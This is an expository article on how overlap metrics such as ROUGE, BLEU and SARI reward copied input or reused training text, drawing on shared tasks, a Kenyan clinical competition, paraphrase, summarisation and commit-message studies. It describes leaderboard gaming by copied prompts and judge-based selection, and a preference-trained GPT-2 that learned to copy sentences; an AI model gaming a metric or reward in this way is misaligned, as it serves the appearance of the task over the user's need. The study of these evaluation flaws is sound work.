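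In the library example, TrenTeam's reply has 33 words and the reference has 32. They share 19 consecutive words, plus a separate "why", which gives the reply a ROUGE-L of 40/65, or 0.62, and a BLEU of 0.56. MilaNLP's 67-word reply calls the claim inaccurate and explains why, but gets a ROUGE-L of 24/99, or 0.24, and an unsmoothed BLEU of zero. Pasting only the one useful knowledge sentence would get a ROUGE-L of 38/52, or 0.73, higher than either reply.

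Russo attributes the verbatim copying to the training data, where replies often contain long stretches of the knowledge sentences, but he notes that the model usually adds something of its own. In his example, the message says that women belong at home with the children. The English reply copies two statistics and ends by saying that women should be free to choose their job. One of the statistics, that women who work without needing to would rather work part-time than full-time, is a poor rebuttal. The model had evidently learned to quote the sentences the reranker picked, whether or not they helped.

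The winning team's paper, *MilaNLP@Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Moscato, Muti and Nozza, 2025), describes a similar case. One of the team's five system versions gave the model all five knowledge sentences without asking it to choose among them. On the development data, this version had the highest ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore in every language, although the margins were small (in English, a BLEU of 5.9 against 4.4 for the version that went on to win).

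The team then read the replies and found that the model had put all the knowledge into them, including irrelevant and hostile sentences. In reply to a message calling Jews criminals, it repeated a claim that Jews had been aggressors after the Second World War. The team left this version out of its submission. Nobody had fine-tuned the model, so a developer could make the same mistake just by choosing among prompts on overlap alone.

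### Copied from the input or memorized from training?

The high overlap scores could come from the knowledge sentences or from the annotator's replies, because the fine-tuned models had seen 396 of those replies in each language they trained on. Most of the evidence suggests that they come from the knowledge sentences.

Fine-tuned systems had lower novelty than the others (0.798 against 0.819), as Bonaldi and colleagues expected, since fine-tuned output resembles the training data. But the human references for the test messages, which no model had trained on, had a novelty of only 0.790, so they resembled the training replies slightly more than the fine-tuned output did. In English, TrenTeam's run 2 had a novelty of 0.781, against 0.777 for the references. An average could hide a few memorized replies, but these scores show no sign of wholesale reuse.

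The only team that didn't use the knowledge sentences trained GPT-2 on hateful messages and replies alone and got a BLEU of 1.7. This low score is some evidence that stock phrases from the training set weren't enough to match the test references. However, GPT-2 is much weaker than the Llama and Qwen models that other teams fine-tuned, and its novelty of 81.3% suggests that it wasn't reproducing many training replies. A program like NNGen, which returns the nearest training answer, would have been a proper test, but no team describes entering one.

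A model given the knowledge sentences doesn't automatically copy them as the annotator did. The top zero-shot entries had the same sentences in their prompts and got BLEU scores between 2 and 5. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the other models to quote as the annotator did, including how much to quote.

A model can also learn some of this from examples in its prompt. In *HW-TSC at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) left GPT-4o-mini's weights unchanged and told it to use key terms from the knowledge verbatim and to match the style and length of some training examples. On the validation data for all four languages, going from one example to 20 raised BLEU from 5.9 to 14.9 and ROUGE-L from 18.6 to 27.2. The average length only fell from 42 words to 39, so the gain didn't come from shorter replies. Using more than 20 examples brought no further improvement.

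A later study, *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models* (Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie, 2026), fine-tuned models on plain pairs of messages and counterspeech replies. It used 11,651 pairs from other datasets and six models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning gave an average BERTScore of 0.526, compared with 0.531 for prompts with one example and 0.519 for prompts with none. In the shared task, fine-tuned systems had a clear lead, 0.776 against 0.734. We would expect this difference between the studies if the shared-task lead came from copying supplied sentences, but the models and data also differ in many other ways. Fine-tuning also produced the lowest novelty and the highest toxicity scores in the 2026 study, but the human raters judged only the one-example replies, so it's unclear whether people would have found the fine-tuned ones worse.

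Some test messages may also be in the training set, but this hasn't been checked. When several knowledge sentences were relevant to a message, the annotator could enter it twice and write a different reply each time. Bonaldi and colleagues don't say whether both copies always went into the same split. Each item includes its message's identifier from the older dataset, so comparing identifiers across the splits would settle this. The effect on scores may be limited, because the two replies were supposed to use different knowledge sentences, and a model that had memorized one reply would match the other poorly.

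### Training for 300, 500 and 3,000 steps

If memorization did raise overlap scores, longer training should raise them further. Farhan and Kaushik (2025), in *Hyderabadi Pearls at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, fine-tuned two models on the English data for different numbers of steps:

| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Novelty | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 300 steps | 52.4 | 42.8 | 77.3 | 501 |
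| Mistral 7B, 500 steps | 43.5 | 34.0 | 77.7 | 441 |
| Llama 3 8B, 300 steps | 44.2 | 34.4 | 78.1 | 493.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, 3,000 steps | 44.5 | 33.6 | 77.8 | 516.5 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 14.8 | 3.3 | 83.3 | 998 |
| Human reference | 100 | 100 | 77.7 | 548 |

These judge scores come from a separate, smaller tournament and are probably out of 1,000. (For anyone comparing them with the official results, the similarity scores suggest that the organisers' table lists this team's English runs in a different order.)

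Mistral did better after 300 training steps than after 500, so Farhan and Kaushik conclude that it was overfitting and recommend fewer steps. For Basque, however, they infer from the loss curves that training for longer carries little risk.

Nothing in this comparison suggests that extra training inflated the overlap scores. Mistral's ROUGE-L fell by nine points, so if the model was overfitting, that lowered its overlap with the references. Its novelty rose slightly, so it wasn't repeating more of the training set either. There seems to have been only one training run per setting, so part of Mistral's drop could be chance. Llama's results barely changed with ten times as much training. With 396 training examples, 3,000 steps is at least seven and a half epochs, and more if each step used several examples.

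The same team also had other models correct the grammar of the 3,000-step Llama's replies. GPT-4o's corrections hardly affected the overlap scores. Mistral's corrections lowered BLEU from 33.6 to 21.5, while the judge score rose slightly, from 516.5 to 526. Even edits meant only to fix grammar can break up the long runs of matching words that BLEU rewards.

### Did the judge just prefer long replies?

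The evidence against the copied replies comes largely from the judge's scores, and the judge may have favoured long replies. The eight best English entries averaged 65 to 88 words per reply, while the references averaged 33. Across all 28 English entries, the rank correlation between average length and judge score is about 0.78. Lyu and colleagues warn that long replies may inflate the judge's scores, and suggest this may explain some of the winner's lead over their own entry.

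In a Basque experiment by Farhan and Kaushik, one model, fine-tuned with a Basque prompt, wrote replies with an average length of 295, about eleven times that of the references. Its judge score was 338.5, compared with 118.5 for the next model and 54.5 for the human references. Farhan and Kaushik take this as a sign that the replies were creative and appropriate, but their length is a simpler explanation.

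Longer replies did not always win, however. The GPT-2 replies averaged 54 words and won only 11% of their comparisons. MilaNLP's two runs that generated Basque directly averaged 50 and 73 words and won about a sixth of their comparisons, presumably because Mistral writes Basque badly. The team's translated replies averaged only 45 words but won 86%.

Entries of similar length had very different win rates. HuaweiTSC's run 1 averaged 38 words and won 58% of its comparisons in English, TrenTeam's run 2 averaged 36 words and won 41%, and RSSN's run 1 averaged 41 words and won 24%. So something besides length affected the judge's choices. But length could still account for much of the gap between HuaweiTSC's 58% and MilaNLP's 90%.

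HuaweiTSC's run 3 also did well despite high overlap. Its ROUGE-L was 46.6 and its BLEU 34.6, close to those of many fine-tuned models, and it won 60% of the time with replies of 39 words. The judge may not have penalized borrowed sentences as long as the model connected them properly.

Model size doesn't explain the difference either. MilaNLP won with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Hyderabadi Pearls fine-tuned a Mistral model of the same size, but none of its English entries won more than 38%. MilaNLP did use a version already trained to follow instructions, which may have helped.

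### Teams that selected replies with the judge

Two teams used JudgeLM to choose what to submit. The organisers had given participants the evaluation code during development, so this was within the rules, but it makes those teams' judge scores harder to interpret.

Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of selecting replies with JudgeLM. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, JudgeLM compared them in pairs over several rounds, and the team submitted the one with the highest rating. Compared with their entry without selection, the English judge score rose from 1635 to 2087.5 out of 2,800, or from 58% to 75% of comparisons. The replies also grew from 38 words to 48, and ROUGE-L fell from 40.4 to 33.6. Both entries used the same generator and prompt, so the higher judge score came only from selecting replies the judge preferred.

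*CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Bennie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used no training data. For each test message, the program started from the knowledge sentences, added random words and had the judge score the results. It passed promising ones to several language models, which wrote new replies, and repeated the process until a reply reached a target score or it reached the maximum number of rounds. This produced 6,915 replies to 400 messages. The judge then compared the six best replies to each message. In effect, the team optimised its replies to the test messages for the official score, and the team won 95% of its comparisons in Basque.

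Selection can't explain the top of the English ranking, though, because MilaNLP and NLP@IIMAS finished ahead of CODEOFCONDUCT and neither team appears to have used the judge to select replies.

### What human readers found

JudgeLM also makes mistakes that no human judge would make. Farhan and Kaushik gave Italian messages to a Mistral model they had fine-tuned on English, and it replied in English. JudgeLM still gave these replies 141.5 out of 300, slightly more than the 131 it gave the human references in Italian.

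Human raters did not rank the full set of entries. Apart from the organisers' reading of 100 instances, the main human evidence is a reading of 50 Italian instances by Moscato and colleagues, the MilaNLP team. Both groups found that pasted knowledge made replies worse. Neither describes a blind comparison, but MilaNLP rejected the version with the better automatic scores, which it had some reason to prefer.

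The human references won 42% of their English comparisons, almost the same as TrenTeam's 41%, and scored lower than TrenTeam's run 2 in Italian and Spanish. If the judge was right, TrenTeam's model imitated its references successfully and the references were mediocre, which wouldn't be surprising at three and a half minutes each. But Moscato and colleagues found that generated replies, even the highest-scoring ones, tended to recite the knowledge without linking it to a final statement against the hateful message. The annotator had supplied that link in the references.

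## How well does copying the input score?

A baseline that returns the whole input does none of the task, so its score shows how much credit a metric gives for copying alone. Even the counterspeech models that pasted knowledge sentences together had to select them. On some datasets this baseline has outscored the best published models, while on others it scores badly. Most of the difference comes from how closely the references resemble the inputs.

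### A copied prompt in the Kenya Clinical Reasoning Challenge

Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, ran the public *Kenya Clinical Reasoning Challenge* (2025), in which entrants predicted how Kenyan clinicians respond to medical cases. The health organisation PATH created the dataset with Moi University. It had 400 training cases and 100 test cases. One case, which a participant quoted in a Zindi discussion, describes a four-year-old who burned a forearm on a hot stove. It is about 130 words long and ends with three questions, on immediate treatment, tetanus and follow-up care.

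The official metric was "ROUGE Score". Zindi did not specify a variant, and participants who tried to work out which one it was couldn't.

*Dear Clinician AI Builders* (Koleshjr, 2025), posted three days before the competition closed, describes submitting each prompt as its own answer after removing mentions of the nurse, line breaks and punctuation. This scored 0.3983. Another participant in the same discussion reported about 0.40 for pasting in the prompt. Koleshjr added that their team's best entry, which was near the top of the leaderboard, used no language model, only "clever statistical combinations of the input prompt".

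Participants had complained about the metric since April. mail_liw (2025), in *Challenging ROUGE*, compared two submissions, and a second participant in that discussion compared two more. With the copied prompt, that makes five reported scores:

| Submission | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, outputs of up to 128 tokens | about 0.40 |
| Lightly cleaned copy of the prompt | 0.398 |
| The same participant's model, with room for full-length answers | 0.33 |
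| Zindi's starter program, which summarised the case | about 0.30 |
| Model tuned to write structured clinical reasoning | 0.28 |

All of these figures come from participants' posts. While the competition was open, the leaderboard used only 20 or 30 of the 100 test cases (both numbers appear in Zindi's rules), so small differences in score mean little. Participants thought their lower-scoring answers were better medicine, but no clinician graded them.

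The copy's high score is easy to explain, though, because responses can restate the case. According to Zindi's description of the data, a response may contain sections such as "Summary:", "Diagnosis:" and "Plan:". The participant who quoted the burn case also quoted three responses to similar cases, and all three open with the patient's age and complaint. Roughly the first third of one response, about a 15-year-old burned while cooking, restates the case. The participant advised others to tell the model to summarise the question before answering it.

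A copied prompt contains no treatment plan, but it can match the part of the reference that restates the case. Suppose the prompt has 130 words, the reference has 120, and they share 50 words in the same order. ROUGE-L with β = 1 is then 100/250, or 0.40. Koleshjr reported about the same score, which could come entirely from the patient's description.

This would also explain why cutting answers short helped. Koleshjr found that a language model's answers scored better when they stopped at about 64 tokens, partway through, than at 256 tokens, which was nearly the whole response. If the model restates the case first, the cut removes the plan, which is where its wording is most likely to differ from the clinician's. The result also suggests that the unnamed variant was F1 and not recall, because cutting an output can't raise its recall. (Another participant believed that longer answers did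 better, so the reports don't entirely agree.)

### Were the leading T5 models copying?

Koleshjr, a participant, wrote that nearly all of the top 50 entries were T5 models "which are not answering anything", but didn't explain how they knew what other teams' models were outputting. T5 was a natural choice anyway, because the rules allowed at most one billion parameters, 2 GB of memory and 100 milliseconds per case.

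T5 can also beat a larger model on a task that has little to do with repeating a prompt. Zhang, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *AEHRC at BioLaySumm 2025*, fine-tuned T5-large (700 million parameters) and a Llama model (3 billion) to rewrite radiology reports for lay readers. T5 did better on nine of ten metrics. A T5 model's place at the top of a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it copies its prompt.

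Comparing the entries' outputs with the prompts would settle the question. One participant came closest to this in the discussions. They read their own T5 model's outputs and reported that the high-scoring ones often would not have been clinically useful.

Zambia_Kuchalo (2025), in *Potential Data Inconsistencies in Kenya Clinical Reasoning Challenge Dataset*, read all 400 training pairs and listed nine in which the reference response addressed a different condition from the prompt and 13 in which the patient's age did not match. If the test set has similar errors, a perfect answer would score badly on a few cases. A copied prompt would also score badly on those cases, so the errors don't explain why copying scores well.

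### How Zindi responded

In May 2025, Zindi's staff answered the complaints and kept ROUGE, which they called simple, widely used and easy to interpret. Participants had asked for BERTScore, but the staff said it would need a lot of testing and promised to compare metrics before future competitions. It's unclear how much BERTScore would have helped, because a copied prompt is about the same patient as the reference and repeats many of its words. Nobody in the discussion tested BERTScore on a copied prompt.

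In a second round of judging, the ten leading teams had to send their code and a video to the host, who awarded the prizes. Clarity of the pitch, practicality of the code and novel ideas counted for 25% each, insights for 15% and clean code for 10%. None of these criteria covers whether the answers were medically right. Zindi could disqualify entries that had no practical value, but the host reviewed only teams that had reached the top ten on ROUGE. Zindi's page lists the winners, Rocky AI, Xmed and Ever_Learners, without their scores.

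The day after the competition closed, *Suggestion* (Brainiac, 2025) asked Zindi to reopen it with a better metric, such as manual scoring by experts. One other participant agreed in a reply.

A year later, Zindi added an LLM judge to a similar competition, the *Multilingual Health Question Answering in Low-Resource African Languages Challenge by ITU* (2026). ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L each have a weight of 0.37, and the judge has a weight of 0.26. The judge compares each answer with its reference and rates it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and language. Teams must submit the same text for all three scores. Zindi also computes a BERTScore for the top solutions. Zindi does not link these changes to the Kenya dispute.

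ROUGE still accounts for 74% of the score, but the judge's 26% could stop a copied prompt from winning. Suppose the Kenya submissions had been scored with this formula, and the judge had given the copied prompts the lowest rating, which counts as zero. With 0.40 on both ROUGE scores, the copy would total 0.30. mail_liw's reasoning model, with 0.28 on both, would get 0.21 from ROUGE and would overtake the copy if the judge rated its answers above about 2.4 out of 5.

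### Parroting in paraphrase generation

A paraphrasing program should keep a sentence's meaning and change its wording, so a program that returns the sentence unchanged has failed. In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) scored unchanged input sentences as paraphrases on three datasets and compared the results with those of the best published models, each trained on at least 100,000 examples.

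They used METEOR and TER as well as BLEU. METEOR matches words between the output and the reference, and gives some credit for related forms and synonyms. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the average reference length, so a lower TER is better.

| Dataset | Metric | Best published model | Unchanged input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BLEU | 45.7 | 65.3 |
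| Twitter | METEOR | 20.2 | 41.7 |
| Quora | BLEU | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| Quora | METEOR | 33.6 | 38.6 |
| Quora | TER (lower is better) | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| MSCOCO | BLEU | 44.0 | 19.0 |
| MSCOCO | METEOR | 34.7 | 23.9 |
| MSCOCO | TER (lower is better) | 37.1 | 70.4 |

The baseline easily outscores the models on Twitter, does about as well on Quora and scores far lower on MSCOCO. These differences come mostly from how each dataset was made. The Twitter pairs are tweets that link to the same web page, and people who share a link often repeat its headline. The Quora pairs are questions with the same meaning. The MSCOCO "paraphrases" are captions that different people wrote for the same picture, and they may not even mention the same things. In an earlier study that Mao and Lee cite, people rated the relevance of such pairs at 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for Quora.

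Copying the input scores badly on MSCOCO partly because many of the references aren't paraphrases of the input, so the low score doesn't clearly count in the dataset's favor.

Mao and Lee couldn't use the same test sentences as the earlier studies because those studies hadn't published their selections. Instead, they scored copied inputs on the entire Quora and Twitter datasets, then on many random samples of the sizes used before. On Quora, the samples' average BLEU was close to the full dataset's score, and no sample scored below 39.98. On Twitter, the samples averaged 75.0, compared with 65.3 for the full dataset. Random samples of thousands of sentences shouldn't differ that much from the whole, so the sampling probably favoured some kinds of tweet. But every Twitter sample scored at least 74.0, far above the best model's 45.7.

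A copy of the input can outscore the best model even when too much is missing for it to be a good paraphrase. On the Twitter dataset, the copy still beat the best model's BLEU score with the first 42% of its words removed, and it beat the best METEOR score with the first 56% removed.

The results could mean that the published models mostly repeated their inputs, or that BLEU and METEOR are the wrong metrics for this task. Mao and Lee leave both possibilities open because the earlier papers showed only a few example outputs. They recommend that researchers whose models score close to the copied input examine what the models change. They also suggest testing whether the paraphrases are useful, for example as extra training data for another model.

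These models learned from far more data than the counterspeech entries did, so the problem can occur without small-data fine-tuning. It arises because BLEU doesn't use the input and therefore can't distinguish a rewritten sentence from an unchanged one.

### Text simplification and SARI

Text simplification has the same weakness to a lesser degree. A simplified sentence usually keeps much of the original, so an unchanged copy of the input already matches most of the reference.

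Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, studied sentence splitting, which breaks a long sentence into shorter ones. They compiled several human-made splits of each sentence and compared BLEU with human ratings. Where splitting was involved, BLEU had little or no correlation with ratings of grammar and preserved meaning, and its correlation with simplicity was often negative. A developer who chose the system with the highest BLEU could therefore choose the one that simplified least.

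Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016) had already proposed a metric that takes the input into account, in *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification*. SARI compares the output with both the input and the references, and scores three kinds of decision: which n-grams the program added, which it kept and which it deleted. In simplified form:

$$\text{SARI} = \frac{F_{\text{add}} + F_{\text{keep}} + P_{\text{del}}}{3}$$

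For additions, precision is the share of the output's new n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's new n-grams that the output contains. $F_{\text{add}}$ is the harmonic mean of the two. $F_{\text{keep}}$ is calculated the same way for n-grams carried over from the input. Deletion uses precision only, because Xu and colleagues considered it worse to delete too much than too little. The full metric averages over n = 1 to 4 and can use several references.

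An example with single words shows the effect. The input is "the physician examined the patient" and the reference is "the doctor examined the patient". One program returns the input, and another writes "the doctor saw the patient", which uses the simpler noun but also changes a verb that the reference keeps.

Both outputs match four of the reference's five words and two of its four bigrams, so their BLEU-2 scores are identical. In SARI, the unchanged sentence adds nothing, so $F_{\text{add}}$ is 0. It keeps five words, four of them correctly, which makes $F_{\text{keep}}$ 8/9. It deletes nothing, so $P_{\text{del}}$ is 0/0, which counts as zero here. The second output adds two words, one of them correct, keeps three of the four words it should have kept, and deletes two words, one of them correctly:

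| Output | BLEU-2 | $F_{\text{add}}$ | $F_{\text{keep}}$ | $P_{\text{del}}$ | SARI (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the physician examined the patient | 0.63 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.30 |
| the doctor saw the patient | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With this convention, an unchanged sentence can't score above 1/3 when the reference adds something. If a program treated 0/0 as 1, the unchanged sentence would score 0.63, and SARI would lose most of its protection against copying. Before relying on SARI for that protection, it helps to score the unchanged input with the same software.

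SARI still depends on the references' wording, so a simple synonym that no annotator chose would earn no credit. It would also not detect training-set reuse, because it scores a memorised phrase like any other addition.

### The first three sentences of a news article

In news summarisation, the usual baseline, called lead-3, copies only the first three sentences of the article. Journalists tend to put the main facts first, so these sentences often make a decent summary, and returning them works better than returning the whole article.

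*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, with several versions of the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, lead-3 had a ROUGE-1 of 40.4, a ROUGE-2 of 17.7 and a ROUGE-L of 36.6. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the dataset's full training set of human summaries scored about the same, with 39.5, 17.0 and 36.7. The best published system at the time scored only slightly higher, with 41.2, 18.7 and 38.3.

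The second dataset, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts with short summaries. Lead-3 got a ROUGE-L of 14.6, just behind the fine-tuned model's 15.0. All scores on this dataset are low, but the near-tie is more surprising here than in news because a Reddit post can begin with a greeting or a digression.

Reporting lead-3's score beside a new model's keeps readers from mistaking a ROUGE score of 39.5 for evidence that the model has learned to summarise, though it doesn't fix ROUGE itself. The organisers of the Kenyan competition could have run a similar check beforehand with a few lines of code.

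### When people prefer the copy

Ziegler and colleagues then trained GPT-2 without reference summaries. People chose the best of four summaries of a text, and a second model learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 learned by trial and error to write summaries that this second model rated highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The main version used 60,000 human choices.

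The resulting model copied. On CNN/Daily Mail, 98% of its sentences came whole from the article, and on TL;DR 71% did. When Ziegler and colleagues started from the model already fine-tuned on human summaries and then applied the same preference training, these shares were only 30% and 6%. They judged 30 summaries per dataset for accuracy, counting a summary as accurate if the source text supported every statement in it:

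| Model | ROUGE-L, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.2 | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 36.7 | 19/30 | 8/30 |
| Trained on human preferences | 33.3 | 29/30 | 26/30 |
| Human summaries, then preferences | 37.1 | 20/30 | 11/30 |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gaps between the copying model and the others are too large to be due to chance. Sentences copied whole from the article usually stay true, while the two models that learned from human summaries paraphrased more and often made errors by swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together.

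The most accurate model did not get the highest ROUGE score. On CNN/Daily Mail, the copying model's ROUGE-L was 3.4 and 3.8 points lower than those of the two models trained on human summaries. Copying therefore doesn't always raise an overlap score. The annotator built the counterspeech references from the supplied sentences, but news summaries are written in somebody's own words, and a model trained on them also learns their length and phrasing.

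The copying model showed some skill in choosing what to copy, rather than always returning the opening lines. It began with the article's first three words in 78% of all CNN/Daily Mail cases, but in only 1.4% of cases where the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". For Reddit posts that began with a greeting or a filler word such as "so", the share was 0.2%. However, GPT-2 also avoided these openings before any fine-tuning.

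Human raters compared summaries of 1,024 articles, with three raters deciding each comparison. They preferred the copying model to the one fine-tuned on human summaries 80% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail and 97% on TL;DR. The copying model also beat the human summaries 84% and 96% of the time, but it lost to lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, winning 40% and 45% of those comparisons.

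The raters may not have been judging quality alone. Ziegler and colleagues told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. Checking for copied sentences is much faster than checking for errors, and Ziegler and colleagues think some hurried raters took this shortcut. They found the preference for lead-3 over human summaries (89% on CNN/Daily Mail and 97% on TL;DR) hard to explain by accuracy alone. Long articles may also have contributed, because the experiment cut each text off at 500 tokens and raters could mistake facts from beyond that point in a human summary for inventions.

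Ziegler and colleagues checked accuracy themselves, so the accuracy counts don't depend on these raters. Of the two results, the gain in accuracy is the better evidence that copying helped.

### Faithfulness and rewording

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) later reported the same conflict between faithfulness and rewording in other summarisers, where summaries that shared fewer words with the source were more likely to contain unsupported statements.

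A summariser that seems more faithful may just be copying more of its input. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) therefore compared models at equal levels of copying. Several methods that seemed to improve faithfulness did not consistently beat a plain model that copied as much as they did. Their own method, which picks the most reworded summary of each article that is still faithful, did better than the plain model. So faithfulness and rewording conflict, but a method can improve faithfulness without copying more.

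Some developers now deliberately encourage copying. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains a model to prefer answers that reuse more of the supplied documents, and reports fewer invented facts with only a few hundred training examples. This makes answers faithful to the documents, which helps only if the documents are right and relevant. One MilaNLP version, for example, was faithful to its input but repeated a knowledge sentence blaming Jews for aggression.

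Faithfulness scores also need a copy baseline. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Metrics Explanation* describes a leaderboard that scores summaries of clinical cases in several languages with ROUGE, BERTScore and an LLM judge that rates faithfulness and completeness. A program that returned the whole case would in principle get full marks from the judge on both, because it would invent nothing and leave nothing out. The output's length would still lower the precision part of ROUGE's F1.

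### Where copying is right

Whether copying is a fault depends on what the user still needs after receiving the text:

| Task | What a copy of the input achieves |
|---|---|
| Answering a factual question from a document | Right, if it returns only the passage with the answer |
| Summarising news | Acceptable, if it picks the important sentences; the whole article is no summary |
| Writing counterspeech | Useful as evidence, but the reply needs an argument of its own |
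| Simplifying a sentence | A failure, unless the sentence was simple already |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | A failure by definition |
| Advising a nurse on a case | A failure, since the nurse wrote or knows the case and needs a plan |

In the first two tasks, changing the wording adds risk and little value. If a document gives a drug dose, repeating the sentence is safer than rewriting it. Penalizing copying in these tasks would encourage developers to build models that reword unnecessarily, and a metric such as SARI, which rewards changes, would be a poor choice.

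In the clinical task, a good response may well begin by restating the case, as the Kenyan clinicians did, so a model shouldn't lose points for doing the same. But Zindi could have separated the summary from the diagnosis and plan in each reference, and scored responses only against the diagnosis and plan. A copied prompt would then have lost most of its matches, while a response that restated the case and then gave a plan would still have earned credit for the plan.

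## How well does reused training text score?

When the references in a dataset resemble one another, a program can score well by copying a reference from the training set. Researchers have tried this on forum questions, code changes and photographs, and the copied text often scored about as well as neural models' output. It is harder to show that a neural model with a similar score has memorized its training text.

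### Forum answers

ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") is a dataset of Reddit questions, such as why almost all boats are white, with paragraph-length answers written by users. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that retrieves Wikipedia paragraphs and writes an answer from them. It topped the public leaderboard, and they then investigated why.

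Each question has about 12 human answers, which serve as the references. Krishna and colleagues compared their system with RAG and BART + DPR, two earlier systems that also retrieve documents, and with several methods that write no text of their own:

| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| A random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
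| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Longest answer to the most similar training question | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 | – |

The random answer is usually about a different topic, but it is written in the style of a forum answer, which is evidently enough to score about 16 points on ELI5. The repeated question scores higher because it contains names and terms that also occur in good answers, much like the copied prompts in the Kenyan competition. An answer copied from the most similar training question scores almost as well as a human answer to the question itself. A program that could see the references and pick the best answer from the seven most similar training questions would score 28.5, higher than anything in the table.

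Without retrieving anything, T5 and BART still outscored the random answer, the repeated question and the borrowed answer, with 19.1 and 20.6 on the test set.

Human readers' preferences differed sharply from the ROUGE-L scores. Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers their system's answer beside the longest human one, and 68% of 203 ratings favoured the human answer, while 14% favoured the system's. The volunteers were mostly computer science students who often didn't know the topic, so they may have missed factual errors in either answer. The human answers scored low partly because Reddit users can read earlier answers to a question and tend to add something different, which reduces the overlap between answers.

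The system's answers averaged 187 tokens, and their length explains some of its lead. When cut to the first 37 tokens, they scored 20.8, close to the score for the longest human answer. Repeating those 37 tokens up to the original length raised the score only to 21.1, while the full answers scored 24.4, so the later text contributed new matches.

#### Had the system memorized its answers?

Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions and found the seven most similar training questions for each. Crowdworkers compared the pairs and judged that 81% of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase among the seven, and that all of them had at least one training question on the same topic. The workers' agreement was only fair (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An automatic paraphrase detector found a match for only 46% of the same questions, but Krishna and colleagues noticed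 that it often missed paraphrases with very different wording. The true share is uncertain, but both estimates are large.

The system also made little use of the documents it retrieved. When Krishna and colleagues replaced them with random Wikipedia paragraphs, ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2, and readers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. The answers must have come mostly from the model's weights, and they may well have been memorized, since the training set contained so many near-duplicate questions.

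If memorized answers produced the score, though, the system should have done clearly worse on questions without a paraphrase in training. It hardly did:

| How the questions were sorted | With a training paraphrase | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector, 1,507 questions | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| Crowdworkers, 300 questions | 24.3 | 24.8 |

The crowdworkers' labels even reverse the order, although only 53 questions had no paraphrase. ROUGE-L may be too crude to detect the difference, since it ranks the system above human answers. The questions without a paraphrase also had training questions on the same topic, so the model could have reused parts of those answers. But while the ELI5 results are good evidence that borrowed answers score well, they are weak evidence that this system was borrowing. Searching its outputs for long passages from the training set would test this more directly.

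### Commit messages

Commit messages provide more direct evidence of reuse. In *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018) examined a neural model that other researchers had trained to turn code changes into messages. The training set had 26,000 commits from popular Java projects. Two raters judged how close 200 of the model's messages were in meaning to the developers' own, and considered 71 of them good. For 70 of those, Liu and colleagues found a nearly identical message in the training set, attached to a similar code change.

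That suggested a much simpler program, and they built NNGen, which reuses the nearest training message. It ran in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the neural model had needed 38 hours of training on a graphics card. NNGen also got the higher BLEU:

| Program | BLEU, original data | BLEU, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model | 31.92 | 14.19 |
| NNGen | 38.55 | 16.42 |

The cleaned data leaves out about 16% of the commits, including messages written by a bot and stock phrases such as "update changelog". Pavel and Rebedea (2021) report in *A Sketch-Based Neural Model for Generating Commit Messages from Diffs* that about 80% of the removed examples involve a single type of file that is very easy to learn. Removing these commits more than halved both scores, though Liu and colleagues concede that the smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

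The n-gram precisions on the original data also point to whole-message reuse. Precision normally falls steeply as n grows, but the neural model's fell only from 38.1 for single words to 31.1, 29.5 and 29.7 for longer n-grams. We would expect this if each message either reproduced its reference almost completely or missed it. On the cleaned data, precision fell as usual, from 24.8 to 9.9.

#### Was the retrieved message any better?

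Six doctoral students rated how similar each program's messages were to the developers' own for 200 cleaned commits, on a scale from 0 to 4. NNGen averaged 1.46 and the neural model 1.34, a small but statistically significant difference. Their ranking matched BLEU's, but BLEU also measures similarity to the developers' messages. The students put more than half of each program's messages in the lowest category.

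The neural model did better than NNGen on 30 of these commits. In 20 of the 30, both messages were poor, and the neural model's was better only because it started with the right verb. In nine of the other ten, its message was identical to a training message, ignoring capitalization, so it had in effect found a better neighbour than NNGen did.

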